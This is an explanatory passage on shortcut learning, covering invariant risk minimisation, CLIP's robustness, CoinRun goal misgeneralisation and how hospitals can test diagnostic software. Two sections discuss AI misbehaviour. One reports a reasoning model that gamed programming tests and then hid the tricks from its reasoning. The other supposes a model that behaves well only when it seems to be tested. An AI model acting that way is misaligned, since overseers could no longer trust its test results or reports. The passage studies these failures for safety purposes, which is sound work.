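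Suppose the background agrees with the label in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another, while the shape agrees with it in 90% from both. The log-odds formula used earlier gives the background a best weight of ln 4 = 1.39 in the first country and ln 9 = 2.20 in the second, so no single set of weights is best in both. If the model sees only the shape, the best weight is 2.20 in both countries.

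Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features with this property:

min<sub>Φ,*w*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *R<sub>e</sub>*(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* ∈ arg min<sub>*v*</sub> *R<sub>e</sub>*(*v* ∘ Φ) for every *e*

Φ turns a photograph into features, *w* turns the features into an answer, and *R<sub>e</sub>* is the average loss in environment *e*, such as one country. Under the condition on the right, no other classifier *v* would do better than *w* with these features in any environment. This is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty, whose strength the developer has to choose.

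IRM fails if the misleading cue is equally reliable everywhere in the training data. If the background predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both countries, its best weight would be the same in both, and IRM would keep it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also describes variants of Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit benchmark, on which the practical version of IRM fails.

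*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other such methods with ordinary training. The comparison covered seven image datasets and 45,900 trained networks, with one environment at a time held out for testing. Ordinary training with carefully chosen settings averaged 67.0% accuracy in the held-out environments. IRM averaged 66.0%, and the best method averaged 67.2%.

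The choice of settings explains part of this result. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using data from the training environments. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Colour is a good cue in the training environments, so the settings that score best there are those that let the model use it. IRM can therefore work, but only if the developer has some information about the new environment, which the method was meant to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that every method assumes something about what stays the same between environments, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

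A newer comparison covers video, sound and text. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods are only marginally better than ordinary training. That fairly describes their results for judging speakers' moods, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. It understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. But the method that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound did worst on motor faults, so a developer could not know in advance which method to use.

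### Broader data

Another remedy is to collect data in which the misleading cue fails more often. The best-known example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with text from the web. When researchers collected a second test set for ImageNet using nearly the same procedure as for the first, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, while CLIP models lost about 6.

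CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which of them mattered. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured "effective robustness":

*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*))

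Here acc<sub>1</sub> is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc<sub>2</sub> is its accuracy on the changed test, and *β* gives the accuracy on the changed test of a typical ImageNet model with the same acc<sub>1</sub>. If typical models with 75% on ImageNet get 63% on the changed test and another model with 75% gets 69%, that model's effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

To test whether the text made the difference, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. A model trained on these pictures with their captions was no more robust than one trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels. They also trained a model on about 15 million varied pictures from Flickr without any text, then taught it ImageNet's categories using labels taken from the captions by a simple word search. This model was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures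 with full captions. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so size alone was not the cause either, and the remaining explanation was the variety of the pictures.

Some of this robustness arises because the training data already contain the supposedly unfamiliar material. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP does well on sketches and other artistic versions of objects largely because it was trained on such pictures. This still benefits users, but it does not mean that CLIP can handle a style missing from its data. In controlled experiments, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on more varied styles helped overall, but that including some sketches, for example, did not always improve recognition of objects the model had never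 seen sketched.

Training on broad data also leaves many shortcuts in place. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to spurious cues than simple classifiers, but worse when a word was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing. The main drawback is the need for so much varied data. A hospital cannot collect 400 million varied X-rays, and web data may contain few examples of what the hospital needs.

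### Rewarding results

Developers can also reward a model for correct results, as they do in mathematics and programming, but the model can still earn the reward through a shortcut.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

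The agent was correctly rewarded only for reaching the coin. But a reward for reaching the end of the level would have had the same value throughout training, so the agent could not tell from its experience which goal was intended. It had the same problem as a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them, but instead of mislabeling a picture, it competently pursued the wrong goal.

An agent that always runs to the end of the level will still pick up some coins on the way. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Without the baseline, the trained agent's score could easily have been mistaken for partial success.

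More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in new levels. But the researchers already knew which cue to vary.

In programming tasks, the tests themselves can be faulty. If a sorting function is tested on only five lists, a program that stores those lists in sorted order passes without sorting anything. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker described a reasoning model that found such loopholes while training on programming tasks. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, or to make the software skip them, and still received the reward. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it often kept using them without mentioning them.

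These failures need different remedies. Better tests would stop the programming model from earning a reward for doing nothing useful. The CoinRun agent's reward was already right, so it needed levels in which the coin was somewhere other than the end.

### Why this matters for safety

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to act honestly, then test whether they do. A model could pass by following the intended rule, or by following a different rule that produces the same behaviour in every situation the developers created. For example, a model that behaves well only when a conversation looks like a test would pass every test that looks like one.

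This is possible but has not been shown for current models in general. Models can pick up the necessary cue, though, as when Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented that it was being tested. CoinRun is only weak evidence about how often large models learn the wrong goal, because it involved a small network and very uniform levels. But it shows that an agent can keep its skills in new conditions while losing the behaviour that training was supposed to teach. A more capable agent that failed this way could do more damage than one that stopped working.

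### How a user can check a system

A user who cannot retrain a model can still test it. For example, a hospital considering software that detects pneumonia in X-rays should test it on the hospital's own X-rays rather than ones from the developer's hospitals. Those X-rays should have been taken after the developer finished training the software, so that it cannot have memorised the answers.

The hospital can also change a suspected cue and leave everything else the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left/right markers. Comparing scores on easy and hard pictures is less informative. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) notes that a lower score on animals in unusual places does not prove that a model relies on backgrounds, because those pictures may be harder for other reasons. A model might also score well without using the animal.

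Measuring accuracy separately for each group of patients can reveal failures that are not visible in the average, but the results for small groups are imprecise. If the software is right about 75% of 56 patients, the margin of error is about 11 points. The hospital needs about 290 patients from that group to reduce it to 5 points. If the group makes up 1% of all patients, a random sample would have to include about 29,000 people, so deliberately seeking out patients from the group takes much less work.

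If the software fails these tests, labelled examples from the new site may help more than a specialised training method. In Dong and colleagues' test on motors, the best specialised method scored 78.2% under new operating conditions, while a model trained on data from those conditions scored 99.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect and label some. The hospital would have to pay experts to label its X-rays, and the retrained model could still learn local shortcuts, such as differences between the ward and emergency department scanners.
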